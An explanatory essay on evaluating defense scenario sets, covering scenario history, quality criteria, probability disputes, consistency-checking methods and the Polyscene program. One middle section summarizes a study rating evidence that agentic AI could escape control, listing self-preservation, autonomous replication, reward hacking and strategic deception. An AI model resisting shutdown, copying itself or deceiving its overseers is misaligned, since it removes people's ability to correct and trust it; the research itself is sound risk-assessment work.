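# Judging the Quality and Decision Impact of Defense Scenario Sets, Including Those on Advanced AI

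## What a defense scenario set is and what it is for

A defense scenario is a written account of one possible future, such as a war, a blockade or the collapse of an alliance, and the events that lead to it. Defense ministries, military staffs and think tanks write scenarios to test their plans, because they cannot know which conflict will come. In a 2019 monograph on the subject for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, the analyst Michael Fitzsimmons quotes several senior officials admitting this. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, liked to say that since Vietnam the American record in predicting the next military engagement had been perfect: "We have never once gotten it right." Planners who accept that they cannot predict the next conflict can still ask how a plan would fare in several different futures.

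In an invented example, a navy must decide how many escort ships to buy to keep supplies flowing to an allied island in 2035. A forecast estimates how likely an event is, such as a 10 percent chance that a hostile neighbor will blockade the island by the end of that year. A scenario describes how events could unfold. For example, in 2033 the neighbor starts inspecting cargo ships near the island and calls this customs enforcement, insurers cancel their cover, half the merchant ships stay away, and the island's government asks the navy to escort the rest. A scenario set combines this story with others. In the second, missiles close the port without warning. In the third, the blockade comes while half the navy is fighting elsewhere. In the fourth, there is no blockade, but an earthquake wrecks the port. The navy can then test fleets of 8, 12 and 20 escorts against all four.

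Once 2035 has passed, a reviewer can score the forecast, at least as one of many by the same forecasters. The scenario can't be scored that way, because its writers never claimed it would happen. Defense planning uses both. *Helping Defense Planners Make More Informed Forecasts*, from the research organization RAND, describes a model built for the US Army that estimates the risk of armed conflicts out to 2040 from historical trends, then the likely American interventions in them, then the forces those interventions would demand. These estimates are forecasts, though uncertain ones. An operational plan differs from both because it applies the forces a military already has to threats it already faces, while scenarios usually look years or decades ahead.

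The line between scenarios and forecasts is disputed. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) sets out the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Opponents say that a probability makes a merely possible story look like a prediction, and that the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention. Stephen Millett, a consultant who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, replies that executives never treat scenarios equally anyway. He says they favor the ones that suit their wishes, and that having to state a probability exposes their hidden assumptions. Both points are fair. When a scenario comes with a probability, a reader should judge the story as a scenario and the probability as a forecast.

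### Origins

Military planners wrote scenarios before they called them that. Early in the twentieth century, the predecessor of today's US Joint Staff wrote "color plans" for wars with particular rivals: Orange for Japan, Black for Germany, Red for the United Kingdom. Officers also wrote opening situations for war games and maneuvers. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote one in which Japan began a war with a surprise air attack on the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and his fellow officers told him it was too improbable to use. The RAND analyst Harvey DeWeerd retells the episode in *Political-Military Scenarios* (1967). He also recalls first hearing "scenario" in a military setting in the summer of 1944, when a general asked for the scenario of a recent event. DeWeerd knew the word only from radio and movie scripts and thought the general was joking.

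In the 1950s, Herman Kahn turned the practice into a method at RAND, the think tank that advised the US Air Force. According to the historian Bretton Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), Kahn had made his reputation in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an outcome by running a random process many times, but he came to distrust such models because of what they left out. In 1957 he and his colleague Irwin Mann separated "statistical uncertainty," the random variation that calculation can handle, from "real uncertainty," which comes from people's differing assumptions and aims and which they thought no calculation of probabilities could capture. Scenarios were meant for real uncertainty. Kahn wanted each one to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

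Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which was soon selling studies of the future to companies as well as to government. Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell, took up the idea, and Wack's work before the 1973 oil shock became the best-known case for using scenarios. According to Millett, they also changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's path of events to an end state, however it was reached. Defense writers have mostly kept Kahn's meaning. The Pentagon published illustrative planning scenarios through the 1990s, and in 2002 it set up a joint process for producing them, now called Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA).

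### The criteria

Readers of scenarios usually judge them by four criteria.

- A scenario is plausible if informed people judge that it could happen, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely.
- It is internally consistent if its parts can all be true together and in the order told.
- It offers challenge to the degree that it contradicts what its users already assume.
- It is relevant to a decision if it bears on a choice its users face and helps them tell the options apart.

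A fifth criterion, range, applies only to the set as a whole. Range is how much the scenarios differ from one another and how much of the possible future they cover. If every scenario in the navy's set began with a blockade after six months of warning, each might meet the other four criteria, but the set would still be bad.

The criteria conflict, and how much plausibility to give up depends on what the set is for. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn and Anthony Wiener call plausibility a great virtue but warn planners not to confine themselves to what is most plausible, since "history is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible." DeWeerd goes further and thinks a writer who must choose between a credible event and one the research needs should sometimes put relevance first, provided the writer openly admits the departure from reality.

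### Four jobs

Much defense planning involves deciding how many ships, brigades or missiles are needed. A scenario that planners use to work this out is called a force planning scenario. In the traditional American procedure, described in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019), the Office of the Secretary of Defense settles on a strategy, picks scenarios that reflect it, and uses analysis of those scenarios to judge the size and mix of forces. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Creative use of scenarios* (1987) describes a similar practice in Cold War nuclear planning, in which American analysts varied their scenarios to show how many nuclear weapons, and of what types, different threats would require.

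For sizing and testing forces, internal consistency and decision relevance matter most. Analysts feed warning times, access to bases and weapon performance into games and simulations, so a contradiction between two details can lead them to the wrong number of ships. Range matters almost as much, because a force built for one war may fail in another. Before the 2002 reform, the Pentagon derived its requirements mostly from a single pair of wars, one with Iraq and one with North Korea. Decades earlier, DeWeerd had made a similar complaint in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (1973), writing that the main deficiency of past defense scenarios was that authors usually wrote them for a crisis or war the user had already chosen.

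When a scenario set is used to explore strategy instead, it matters most that the set challenges its users' beliefs. They want to find out whether the beliefs under their plan are sound, and a set that agrees with those beliefs teaches them little. Wack wanted managers at Shell to "question their own model of reality" (quoted in Crawford, *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*). Kahn and Wiener add that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, which is especially useful in defense because real cases of nuclear war are scarce. Fine detail matters less for exploring strategy, and it may even get in the way if it draws the discussion toward topics like ramp space at airports.

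A set can also give warning. The path matters more here than the end state because it supplies signposts, which are observable events or measures that show which scenario is coming about and prompt a review of the plan. In the island example, a jump in shipping insurance rates would be a signpost. A scenario in the Wilson and Wack sense has no steps, so it supplies few signposts. Warning also depends on the set's range, since nobody watches for a future it leaves out, and on whether the people who must watch find the scenarios plausible. Ridgway's scenario had the right attack on Pearl Harbor, but those people did not find it plausible. Mazarr and colleagues propose a "scenario skunkworks," a small team that would constantly produce rough scenarios, look for emerging dangers and pass on candidates for full study.

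The fourth job of a scenario set is to persuade an audience, which official descriptions seldom discuss at length. DeWeerd wrote that some authors write a scenario expressly to make a weapon or strategy look good, a practice he called "dangerous and objectionable." Persuasion need not be dishonest, since legislators do need some context for a budget. As defense secretary in the 1960s, Robert McNamara presented his programs to Congress with a description of the world situation that often ran to thirty printed pages. F. G. Hoffman (2016), in *U.S. Defense Policy and Strategy*, notes that policymakers use the same force constructs, the official formulas for how many conflicts a military must handle, both to size and shape the force and to explain it when they ask for money. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, is harsher about the Pentagon's reviews after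 1993. It says they added new missions to the old invasion scenarios and so let the services justify programs they already had.

An advocate can easily make one scenario plausible and consistent, so a skeptical reader can't rely much on either quality. Range and challenge are better checks, especially whether the set includes any future in which the sponsor's program is useless.

One set rarely does all of this well. In *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, Fitzsimmons (2018) lists the choice between a few detailed scenarios and many simple ones among six standing dilemmas, and observes that the Pentagon tends to favor detail. A few detailed scenarios suit force sizing, but exploration and warning need a wider range. In the 2019 monograph, he blames much of SSA's trouble on trying to serve strategy and weapons programs with the same products. This is one participant's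 judgment, though he also drew on interviews with more than a dozen officials.

### Document, process and effect

An official who calls a scenario exercise a success may be praising the document, the process that produced it, or its effect. The five criteria apply to the document. The process includes who took part, whether the people who will make the decisions were among them, how the writers chose and recorded their assumptions, and who reviewed the drafts. The effect is whatever changed because the scenarios existed.

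Scenario practitioners often put the process first. Hughes, in a review of the literature, distinguishes exercises in which a scenario's content leads directly to action from those in which the learning along the way matters more than the finished text. Valuing the learning more is reasonable, but it also suits anyone selling workshops, because a weak document no longer counts against the exercise. Consulting everyone does not guarantee a good document. Fitzsimmons describes how Pentagon offices that needed one another's consent tended to settle disputes by compromise. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the scenario gave some of it to each and left out the hard choice between them.

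A scenario's quality also doesn't determine its effect on decisions. Ridgway's colleagues dismissed his scenario even though it was good. A poor scenario tailored to make a weapon look good can still help win funding for it. Fitzsimmons reports that planners in the Pentagon's 2011 strategy review had a more varied and better integrated scenario set than ever before, but that it had little influence on the result.

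### The ladder of effects

"Impact" is too loose a term for the possible effects of a scenario set. These effects can be divided into four steps, each harder to prove than the one before it.

| Step | In the island example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| People's beliefs change | Admirals come to think that a blockade could begin as customs inspections | Written judgments from before and after, ideally compared with those of similar officers who never saw the scenarios |
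| The options considered change | A scheme to charter and insure merchant ships enters the discussion | Dated drafts, minutes or briefings that show the option arriving after the scenarios and because of them |
| The decision changes | The navy buys 12 escorts and the charter scheme; it had been heading for 20 escorts | The documents above, plus good grounds for thinking that it would otherwise have bought 20 |
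| The outcome improves | The island stays supplied in a crisis, or the navy meets the same need for less money | A comparison with what the other choice would have brought |

Evidence that a lower step was reached does not show that a higher one was. For example, admirals may change their minds but find that the budget is already fixed. The steps also need not come in order. A minister may change a decision because the scenarios persuaded the legislature, even if nobody in the ministry believes anything new.

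The usual evidence for the first step is testimony, which is weak. People who spend two days in a workshop tend to say they learned something, and after a crisis they may remember having expected it. Judgments they wrote down beforehand are much stronger evidence.

The third step is decision impact in the strict sense, which means that the scenarios led an institution to decide something it would not otherwise have decided. A mention of the scenarios in the final strategy does not prove this, because officials can cite a scenario to support a choice they have already made. There are usually other possible causes as well. In CSBA's reading, operations in the field and periodic budget cuts, rather than new force planning policies, drove the largest changes in American forces after 1993. Anyone who credits a scenario set with a change in those years therefore has to rule out the budget first.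 A set that changes no decision may still have been worth writing if the plan passed a hard test, but that result counts under the first step, as better-founded confidence.

Luck makes the fourth step harder to judge. Bad weather can make a sound purchase turn out badly, and the war a fleet was built for may never come, which leaves no outcome to compare. Even in business, where published results should make the comparison easier, Fosbrook calls the link between Shell's scenarios and better strategy or profits questionable. She did not try to trace how companies used the scenarios planners gave them, because access to the records is restricted. Defense records pose a similar problem, since ministries classify many of them.

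## Plausibility and internal consistency

Scenario writers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to plausible scenarios. Two naval analysts can agree that a neighbor could blockade an island by 2035, for example, and still disagree about whether to estimate the probability. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes three schools. Followers of Intuitive Logics, the workshop method associated with Shell, write several stories that explore the limits of the possible and attach no probabilities. Followers of La Prospective, a French method, and of Probabilistic Modified Trends rely on quantitative models and look for the most probable scenarios.

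### The dispute over probabilities

Those who refuse to use probabilities argue that a probability must be based on a record of similar events. A navy can say how likely an escort is to be in repair on a given day because it has years of repair records for dozens of ships, but nobody has a comparable record of a particular neighbor blockading a particular island. According to Wright and colleagues, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is among the researchers who think probabilities are inappropriate for such unique events.

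The economist G. L. S. Shackle argued in 1949 that nobody can list every possible future. Probabilities need a full list because they have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose planners give the four island scenarios 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and then someone points out that the neighbor might simply buy the port. If that deserves 10 percent, the planners must take it from the other four scenarios, although they have learned nothing new about blockades, missiles or earthquakes. They could have reserved some probability for "anything else," but then they would have had to guess how likely the futures they had not imagined were.

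Shackle proposed that people record how surprised they would be by each outcome instead. The planners can then rate the sale of the port as mildly surprising and leave their other ratings alone. Wright and colleagues report that James Derbyshire showed in 2017 how Shackle's theory could give Intuitive Logics the formal axioms its critics said it lacked. Surprise is a coarse measure, though, because two outcomes that would surprise nobody get the same rating even if one is ten times as likely as the other. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi accept this coarseness on purpose in *Polyscene* (2026). Their software treats all the scenarios it generates as equally plausible, so that familiar futures get no advantage over strange ones.

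The best argument for probabilities is that budget decisions depend on them. Suppose eight more escorts would cost $8 billion and would prevent a loss that ministers value at $100 billion if the blockade came. The purchase is worth making if the chance of the blockade is higher than 8 percent, the cost divided by the loss. A ministry that decides on these grounds is judging whether the chance is above or below 8 percent, even if its document gives no number. Leaving the number out makes that judgment harder for a colleague to question, which was also Millett's complaint about executives who favor some scenarios without saying so.

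Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios reply that planners can look for a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably in every scenario, so the odds matter less. Wright and colleagues recommend this approach and suggest flexible contracts and spare capacity as ways to achieve it. But a strategy is robust only against the scenarios someone chose to include. Planners don't prepare for every conceivable enemy at once, and when they leave a war out, they have usually judged it too unlikely to pay for. Pentagon officials have argued over such judgments in their own planning scenarios. Wright and colleagues also concede that users of the basic Intuitive Logics method often compare options by giving each a few ticks or crosses per scenario, and that the method does not handle trade-offs between competing aims.

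Much of the disagreement goes away once planners separate the specific story from the type of event. A probability for the full island story, with customs inspections in 2033 and nervous insurers, is of little use because the real future will almost certainly differ in some detail. The budget depends on the chance of any blockade during the ships' service life. Planners only need to judge whether that chance is above or below about 8 percent, which they can often do even when they would struggle to choose between 15 and 25 percent. When they can't tell, the scenario set can still show which options would protect against a blockade at low cost.

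### Why vivid detail misleads

People also tend to judge a detailed story more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the classic demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom used scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations.

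An invasion together with a break in relations cannot be likelier than a break in relations, because every future that contains both contains the break. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47 percent for the two together and 0.14 percent for the break, so they rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely. (These are geometric means, which a few very high guesses distort less than they would an ordinary average.) A question about American oil consumption gave the same pattern. The average estimate was 0.22 percent for a 30 percent drop in 1983 and 0.36 percent for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

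Tversky and Kahneman argue that the added event, a Soviet invasion of Poland, supplies a cause for the superpowers to break off relations, which is otherwise hard to imagine. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual's answers were inconsistent, and the error appears only when the groups are compared. Readers of a scenario likewise see the full story without a simpler version to compare it with.

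The experiment shows that the two estimates can't both be right, and that professionals gave a higher estimate when they were given a reason for the event. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The people who saw only the break in relations may have failed to think of Poland and guessed too low. In that case, the detail partly corrected a failure of imagination, which is one purpose of scenarios.

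Writing scenarios may have a similar effect on the writers. Wright and colleagues argue that people who imagine a sequence of events judge it more likely than the probabilities of the separate events justify. They add that a set of several scenarios at least offers different chains of cause and effect. That should make it harder for writers to become attached to one, though they may still overestimate the likelihood of them all.

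Multiplication shows how large the error can be. The island story has five steps: the neighbor starts inspections, insurers cancel their cover, half the merchant ships stay away, the island's government asks for escorts, and the neighbor challenges the first convoy. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. A reader who finds every step likely will tend to find the story likely too, even though it would fail at some step about two times out of three.

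The result also depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. A five-step story has a 59 percent chance if each step is 90 percent likely, and a 17 percent chance if each is 70 percent likely. Adding a sixth step at 80 percent to a story whose other steps are also at 80 percent makes it richer but lowers its chance from 33 to 26 percent.

The chance of a clash at sea may still be higher than 33 percent, because a fishing dispute or a collision could also cause one. A reviewer can guard against being swayed by the story by writing down the end state in one sentence, estimating how likely it is before reading how it comes about, and then listing other ways it could happen.

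### Rating the evidence behind a scenario

Reviewers who don't want to give a probability can examine the evidence for the claims a scenario rests on, which is better than asking whether the story feels possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for scenarios in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. Some risk analysts define plausibility as a combination of likelihood and the strength of the knowledge behind it. Uuk and colleagues leave out likelihood, because few studies in the field give probabilities, and rate only how good the evidence is and whether it supports or contradicts the claims.

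| Quality of the evidence | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence goes against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| High | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Low | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Very low | Speculative | Speculative |

The researchers used earlier writing on how AI systems might escape control to identify eight properties that such a system would need, and found 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies tested for more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to rate. Three of the researchers separately rated each pair as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on three kinds of validity, and they used the majority rating. Construct validity is whether the study measures the property it claims to measure, content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of that property, and external validity is whether the result would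 hold outside the experiment.

Fixed rules turn the scores into a label. A single "insufficient" makes a study speculative, whatever its other scores. If a study has no "insufficient" scores, two or three "reasonable" scores make its finding highly plausible or highly implausible, and fewer make it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Each property then gets the label of its best evidence, unless conflicting studies lower it. The last column below shows how the labels might change if the raters had been stricter or more generous.

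| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Label | Strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acting, planning and using tools without supervision | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
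| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the measure it is trained on | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
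| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get some result | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues sum up loss of control as "weakly plausible," but they don't combine the eight labels into one rating, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. This is sensible because when a scenario needs several properties at once, modest evidence for each is weaker evidence for all of them together, just as the five-step story was less likely than any of its steps.

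The label "speculative" can mean that the studies were poor or that decent studies disagreed. Autonomous replication got the label because one study reported that AI systems had copied themselves, while another found that models fell short on the tasks that replication requires. The evidence covers models released up to mid-2025, so a finding that those models lacked a property is weak evidence that models of late 2026 lack it.

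None of the 25 pairs scored "reasonable" on external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think no responsible experiment could earn that score for the most dangerous properties. Defense planners have the same difficulty with nuclear war. Evidence may be weak because of limits on what researchers can safely test, so its quality may be a poor guide to the danger. Uuk and colleagues therefore treat a weak rating as a reason to collect more evidence, not to drop the subject.

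A defense reviewer could use the same approach to check each claim in the island story. One claim is that merchant ships would stay away. The Red Sea case supports this, since container lines diverted from mid-December 2023 after attacks on ships there. Construct validity is good because the case involves the right behavior. External validity is doubtful because the Red Sea ships were avoiding attacks, while the island's ships would be avoiding customs officers. The claim is therefore weakly plausible, and the reviewer could next look for cases in which ships faced inspections but not attacks.

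### Screening combinations in pairs

A reviewer can sometimes find a contradiction without evidence from outside the scenario, but the number of possible combinations makes consistency hard to check. Scenario writers usually build a set from a few drivers, the uncertain factors whose outcomes distinguish one future from another. For the island, these might be the neighbor's policy, the health of the alliance, the world economy, the range of the neighbor's missiles and the navy's budget. If each of these five drivers can end up in one of four states, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible futures, too many for a workshop to read one by one.

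Morphological analysis deals with this by judging pairs of states. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the general method, and Tom Ritchey later built a computer-aided version at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Five drivers with four states each form ten pairs of drivers, and each pair has 16 combinations of states, so there are 160 combinations to judge. For each one, the analysts ask whether the two states could exist together, such as a collapsed alliance and a doubled navy budget. If they answer no, the computer deletes every future containing that combination. A single rejection rules out 64 of the 1,024 futures, because the other three drivers can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 ways. If analysts rejected four of the 16 combinations for each pair of drivers at random, about 58 futures would survive. A group can judge all 160 combinations in a day or two and then read the surviving futures.

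Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair of states. The two may contradict each other logically, like a sealed port and normal traffic through it. They may conflict with what is known about the world, like a deep depression and a shipbuilding boom. Or somebody may find the combination unacceptable, such as a future in which the government abandons its ally. Only a logical contradiction is strictly an inconsistency. Analysts who reject a pair because experience makes it look improbable are judging its likelihood, even if they have refused to give any scenario a probability. Rejecting a pair because it is unacceptable removes a future that the navy may need to think about. A reviewer should therefore ask why analysts rejected each pair.

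Judging drivers in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three are combined. Suppose the navy can afford either 20 escorts or a new class of submarines on a flat budget, and both only if the budget grows. Every pair is consistent, but a future with the escorts, the submarines and a flat budget is impossible. Someone has to notice this when reading the scenarios that passed the pairwise check.

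### Cross-impact balance

Two states may be compatible even though one makes the other less likely. An insurer can keep covering ships that a hostile navy is stopping to inspect, so the pair would pass the screening, but the inspections would put pressure on the insurer to cancel. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance analysis, published in 2006, was designed to account for such influences. Analysts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of every other driver, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Because influence can differ in each direction, five drivers with four states each need 320 scores, twice the number of cells in the pairwise grids.

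To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the pressure on every state of every driver:

B(j, s) = Σ C(i → j, s), summed over every driver i other than j

Here C(i → j, s) is the score for how strongly driver i's state in the scenario promotes state s of driver j. The sum, B, is the impact balance of state s, which measures how strongly the other drivers together promote it. A scenario is consistent if no driver has an alternative state with a higher balance than the one it has in the scenario.

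A small example with invented scores uses three drivers with two states each, which gives eight possible scenarios. To keep the table short, each score counts with the opposite sign for the driver's other state, so +3 toward cancelled cover is also −3 toward keeping it.

| If this is true | Push toward inspections | Push toward cancelled cover | Push toward escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbor inspects ships | | +3 | +2 |
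| The neighbor leaves ships alone | | −2 | −2 |
| Insurers cancel cover | +2 | | +1 |
| Insurers keep cover | −1 | | −1 |
| The navy sends escorts | −1 | −1 | |
| The navy stays home | 0 | 0 | |

In one story, the neighbor inspects ships, insurers keep their cover and the navy sends escorts. This story fails the consistency test, though a ministry might like it because the escorts have reassured the market. The inspections contribute +3 to the push toward cancelled cover and the escorts contribute −1, for a total of +2. The balance for keeping cover is therefore −2, lower than the balance for cancelling it.

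If the insurers cancel their cover, the push toward inspections is +2 − 1 = +1, the push toward cancelled cover is still +2, and the push toward escorts is +2 + 1 = +3. The scenario is consistent because every driver is in its favored state. By the same sums, only one other scenario is consistent, the one in which the neighbor leaves ships alone, insurers keep their cover and the navy stays home.

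The result can depend on a single score. If the analysts decide that escorts strongly discourage inspections, they might change that score from −1 to −3. The push toward inspections in the blockade story then becomes +2 − 3 = −1, and the story fails. Only the quiet scenario is left, so the navy's set no longer includes a blockade. Strategists disagree about whether escorts would deter the neighbor, and the score in that one cell of the table depends on the answer. Reviewers should check which scenarios disappear when the disputed scores change by a point or two.

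The method also favors futures that would last. A crisis may be out of balance for months, with insurers undecided and the neighbor unsure whether to go on, and a navy may have to act during that time. A stable end state may be good enough for force sizing, but for warning, planners should also look at scenarios that narrowly fail the test.

### Consistent endings and impossible paths

Pairwise screening and cross-impact balance both examine a combination of states at one moment. Neither tests how the world got there, so a consistent end state can still be unreachable. For example, a scenario might have 20 escorts guarding the island during a blockade in 2035, which is consistent in itself. But if the navy orders the last eight in 2034 and each takes five years to build, those eight could not be ready in time.

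Abdelwahed and colleagues give an example based loosely on the 1973 oil crisis. A rule says that only a united oil cartel can impose an embargo. In the story, a united cartel imposes an embargo and then splits. Each event is allowed when it happens, but the story now has a divided cartel enforcing a joint embargo. If the cartel later reunited, a check of only the final state would miss the problem. The solution is to apply the rule to every state, so that an embargo in force always requires a united cartel.

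Their program, Polyscene, is built around rules of this kind. The analyst lists the actors, the starting situation, the events that can happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also sets a budget, the largest number of events a story may contain. The program searches for every ending it can reach within the budget and returns one story for each. In the oil example with a budget of three events, 14 event sequences are possible, counting the one in which nothing happens, and the program keeps two.

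Besides the consistency rules, the program applies plausibility conditions, which Abdelwahed and colleagues took mainly from research on computer-generated stories. An actor's action must increase something the actor wants, respond to an action aimed at that actor, or lead to an action that does one of these. Each later action must connect to an earlier one. A chance event, such as the outbreak of a war, must lead to something an actor does. An actor cannot act from a situation that has already occurred in the story.

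These conditions usefully remove pointless and disconnected stories. They also resemble what misled the forecasters in Istanbul, because a story in which everything has a motive and a cause seems more likely than it is. Real crises contain accidents that lead nowhere and actions that serve nobody. A story that passes the program's tests is coherent, but whether it is plausible in the ordinary sense still depends on evidence for the events and motives that the analyst put in.

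### Testing the program on past wars

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the program on China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of January 1, 2021. They defined 65 types of event, from public statements to armed attacks, and set a limit of five events. They worked out relations between the countries mostly from the previous week of machine-coded news. The program returned eight endings, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Across these endings, Iran and Russia each fought Ukraine and the United States, and Iran also fought Israel. By January 1, 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States). None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every ending had fought.

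The result is less impressive than it looks, because the program's starting situation already pointed to the likely wars. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But the starting situation classed Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and two of the three wars were between those pairs. It classed four more pairs as tense: Russia with Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and China with the United States. The program put all three hostile pairs and two of the four tense ones at war. A random choice of two tense pairs would have included Russia and Ukraine half the time. An informed planner in 2021 would surely have included them, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and had backed a war in eastern Ukraine ever since.

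Hindsight could have shaped the setup in several ways. Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026 and chose their six countries knowing who had fought. A list drawn up blind might have included India and Pakistan, which exchanged strikes in May 2025, or some of the many pairs of rivals that stayed at peace. They also wrote the escalation rules and kept hand-made tables of alliances, borders, sanctions and which states wanted to change the existing order. They dated the table entries, but someone who knows what happened can unintentionally choose the categories that turn out to matter. They fairly describe the comparison as an illustration of what the program would have produced, "rather than as a standalone test."

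Other choices are less suspicious. The thresholds for reading the news were set on weeks from 2020, before the test period began. The budget of five made little difference, because a budget of four produces wars between the same five pairs. The scoring was generous, though. A pair counted as in conflict at the start only if the news recorded at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week, but a two-day exchange of strikes was enough at the end, and the fighting between Iran and the United States in June 2025 lasted three days.

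The scoring also covers only the endings, although the program is meant to produce believable paths. In the story that ends with war between only Iran and the United States, Iran masses its forces and strikes. But in June 2025, the United States struck first, at three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. The story of the war in Ukraine correctly has Russia massing forces before it attacks, but it also has Ukraine appealing for help against Russia to Iran, which went on to supply Russia with drones. The program may have been able to produce better stories, but it returns only one for each ending, so the test doesn't show whether it could.

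A second trial, on shipping disruptions, had the same weakness. For the Panama Canal, the program correctly included a future in which ships were diverted and the canal stayed open, but in its story the authorities cleared a blockage and ships sailed through the Strait of Magellan. In reality there was a drought, and Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by rail, an option the model did not contain. A company that had prepared for that story would have watched for the wrong signposts. For the Suez Canal, the program missed the car and tire factories that stopped production in January 2024, because a story that reached a stoppage needed more than five events.

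Abdelwahed and colleagues could easily set up a better test by fixing the countries, rules and budget now, publishing the endings, and having someone else score them in 2031 against a list of rival pairs drawn up by regional experts. The scorer should score the order of events as well as who fought.

### What agreement can hide

A scenario can pass every check in this section and still be wrong. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. These beliefs were consistent with each other and with the fact that Egypt did not yet have the aircraft. They would have passed any test for contradictions, but Egypt and Syria attacked together on October 6.

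Ridgway's fellow officers agreed that an attack on Pearl Harbor was implausible, and more reviewers would not necessarily have caught the mistake. Wright and colleagues describe plausibility in scenario work as a group's negotiated sense of what is broadly reasonable, and they note that teams from one organization seldom see the world very differently. When such a team agrees that a scenario is plausible, the agreement may only reflect what its members already believed.

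Raters who work separately can still agree because they relied on the same source. Uuk and colleagues had three raters, who showed fair agreement beyond chance, but they did not strictly prevent the raters from seeing the same AI-written comments on the studies before scoring. In a ministry, the shared source is more often an intelligence estimate. If five officials all learned what they know about a neighboring country from one estimate, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that estimate. A reviewer should therefore ask each rater what they based their judgment on before counting how many agree.

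## Challenge to assumptions and relevance to a decision

A reviewer can check whether a scenario is plausible and internally consistent without knowing who will use it. To judge whether it challenges assumptions or is relevant to a decision, the reviewer has to compare it with a particular user's plan. For example, a scenario in which a neighbor blockades an island by inspecting cargo ships would challenge a navy that expects any blockade to begin with missiles, but not a coast guard that already has weekly disputes with the neighbor's customs officers. The scenario is relevant to a ministry deciding how many escorts to buy, but not to the same ministry's decision about where to build its next barracks.

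Before judging whether scenarios challenge assumptions or are relevant to a decision, a reviewer has to write down who will use them, what those users expect to happen, and which options they are choosing between. In Polyscene, a scenario-writing program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, the analyst similarly has to enter the organization's concerns and a "conventional outcome," the future the organization already expects. The program uses the concerns to test scenarios for relevance and the conventional outcome to test them for challenge.

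A scenario can challenge assumptions without being relevant to a decision, or the reverse. For a navy choosing between 12 escorts and 20, a scenario in which a comet destroys the capital contradicts nearly everything the navy believes but doesn't help it choose. If the navy already expects a blockade, making it last two months longer in a scenario contradicts very little, yet this could settle the choice if 12 escorts would wear out in the extra time.

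### Finding the assumptions that carry weight

The most direct way to test whether scenarios challenge a plan is to list the assumptions it depends on and check whether any scenario contradicts them. RAND developed a method for this, Assumption-Based Planning, while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps. Planners identify the plan's important assumptions, work out which could fail, and define signposts that would reveal a failure. They then define shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

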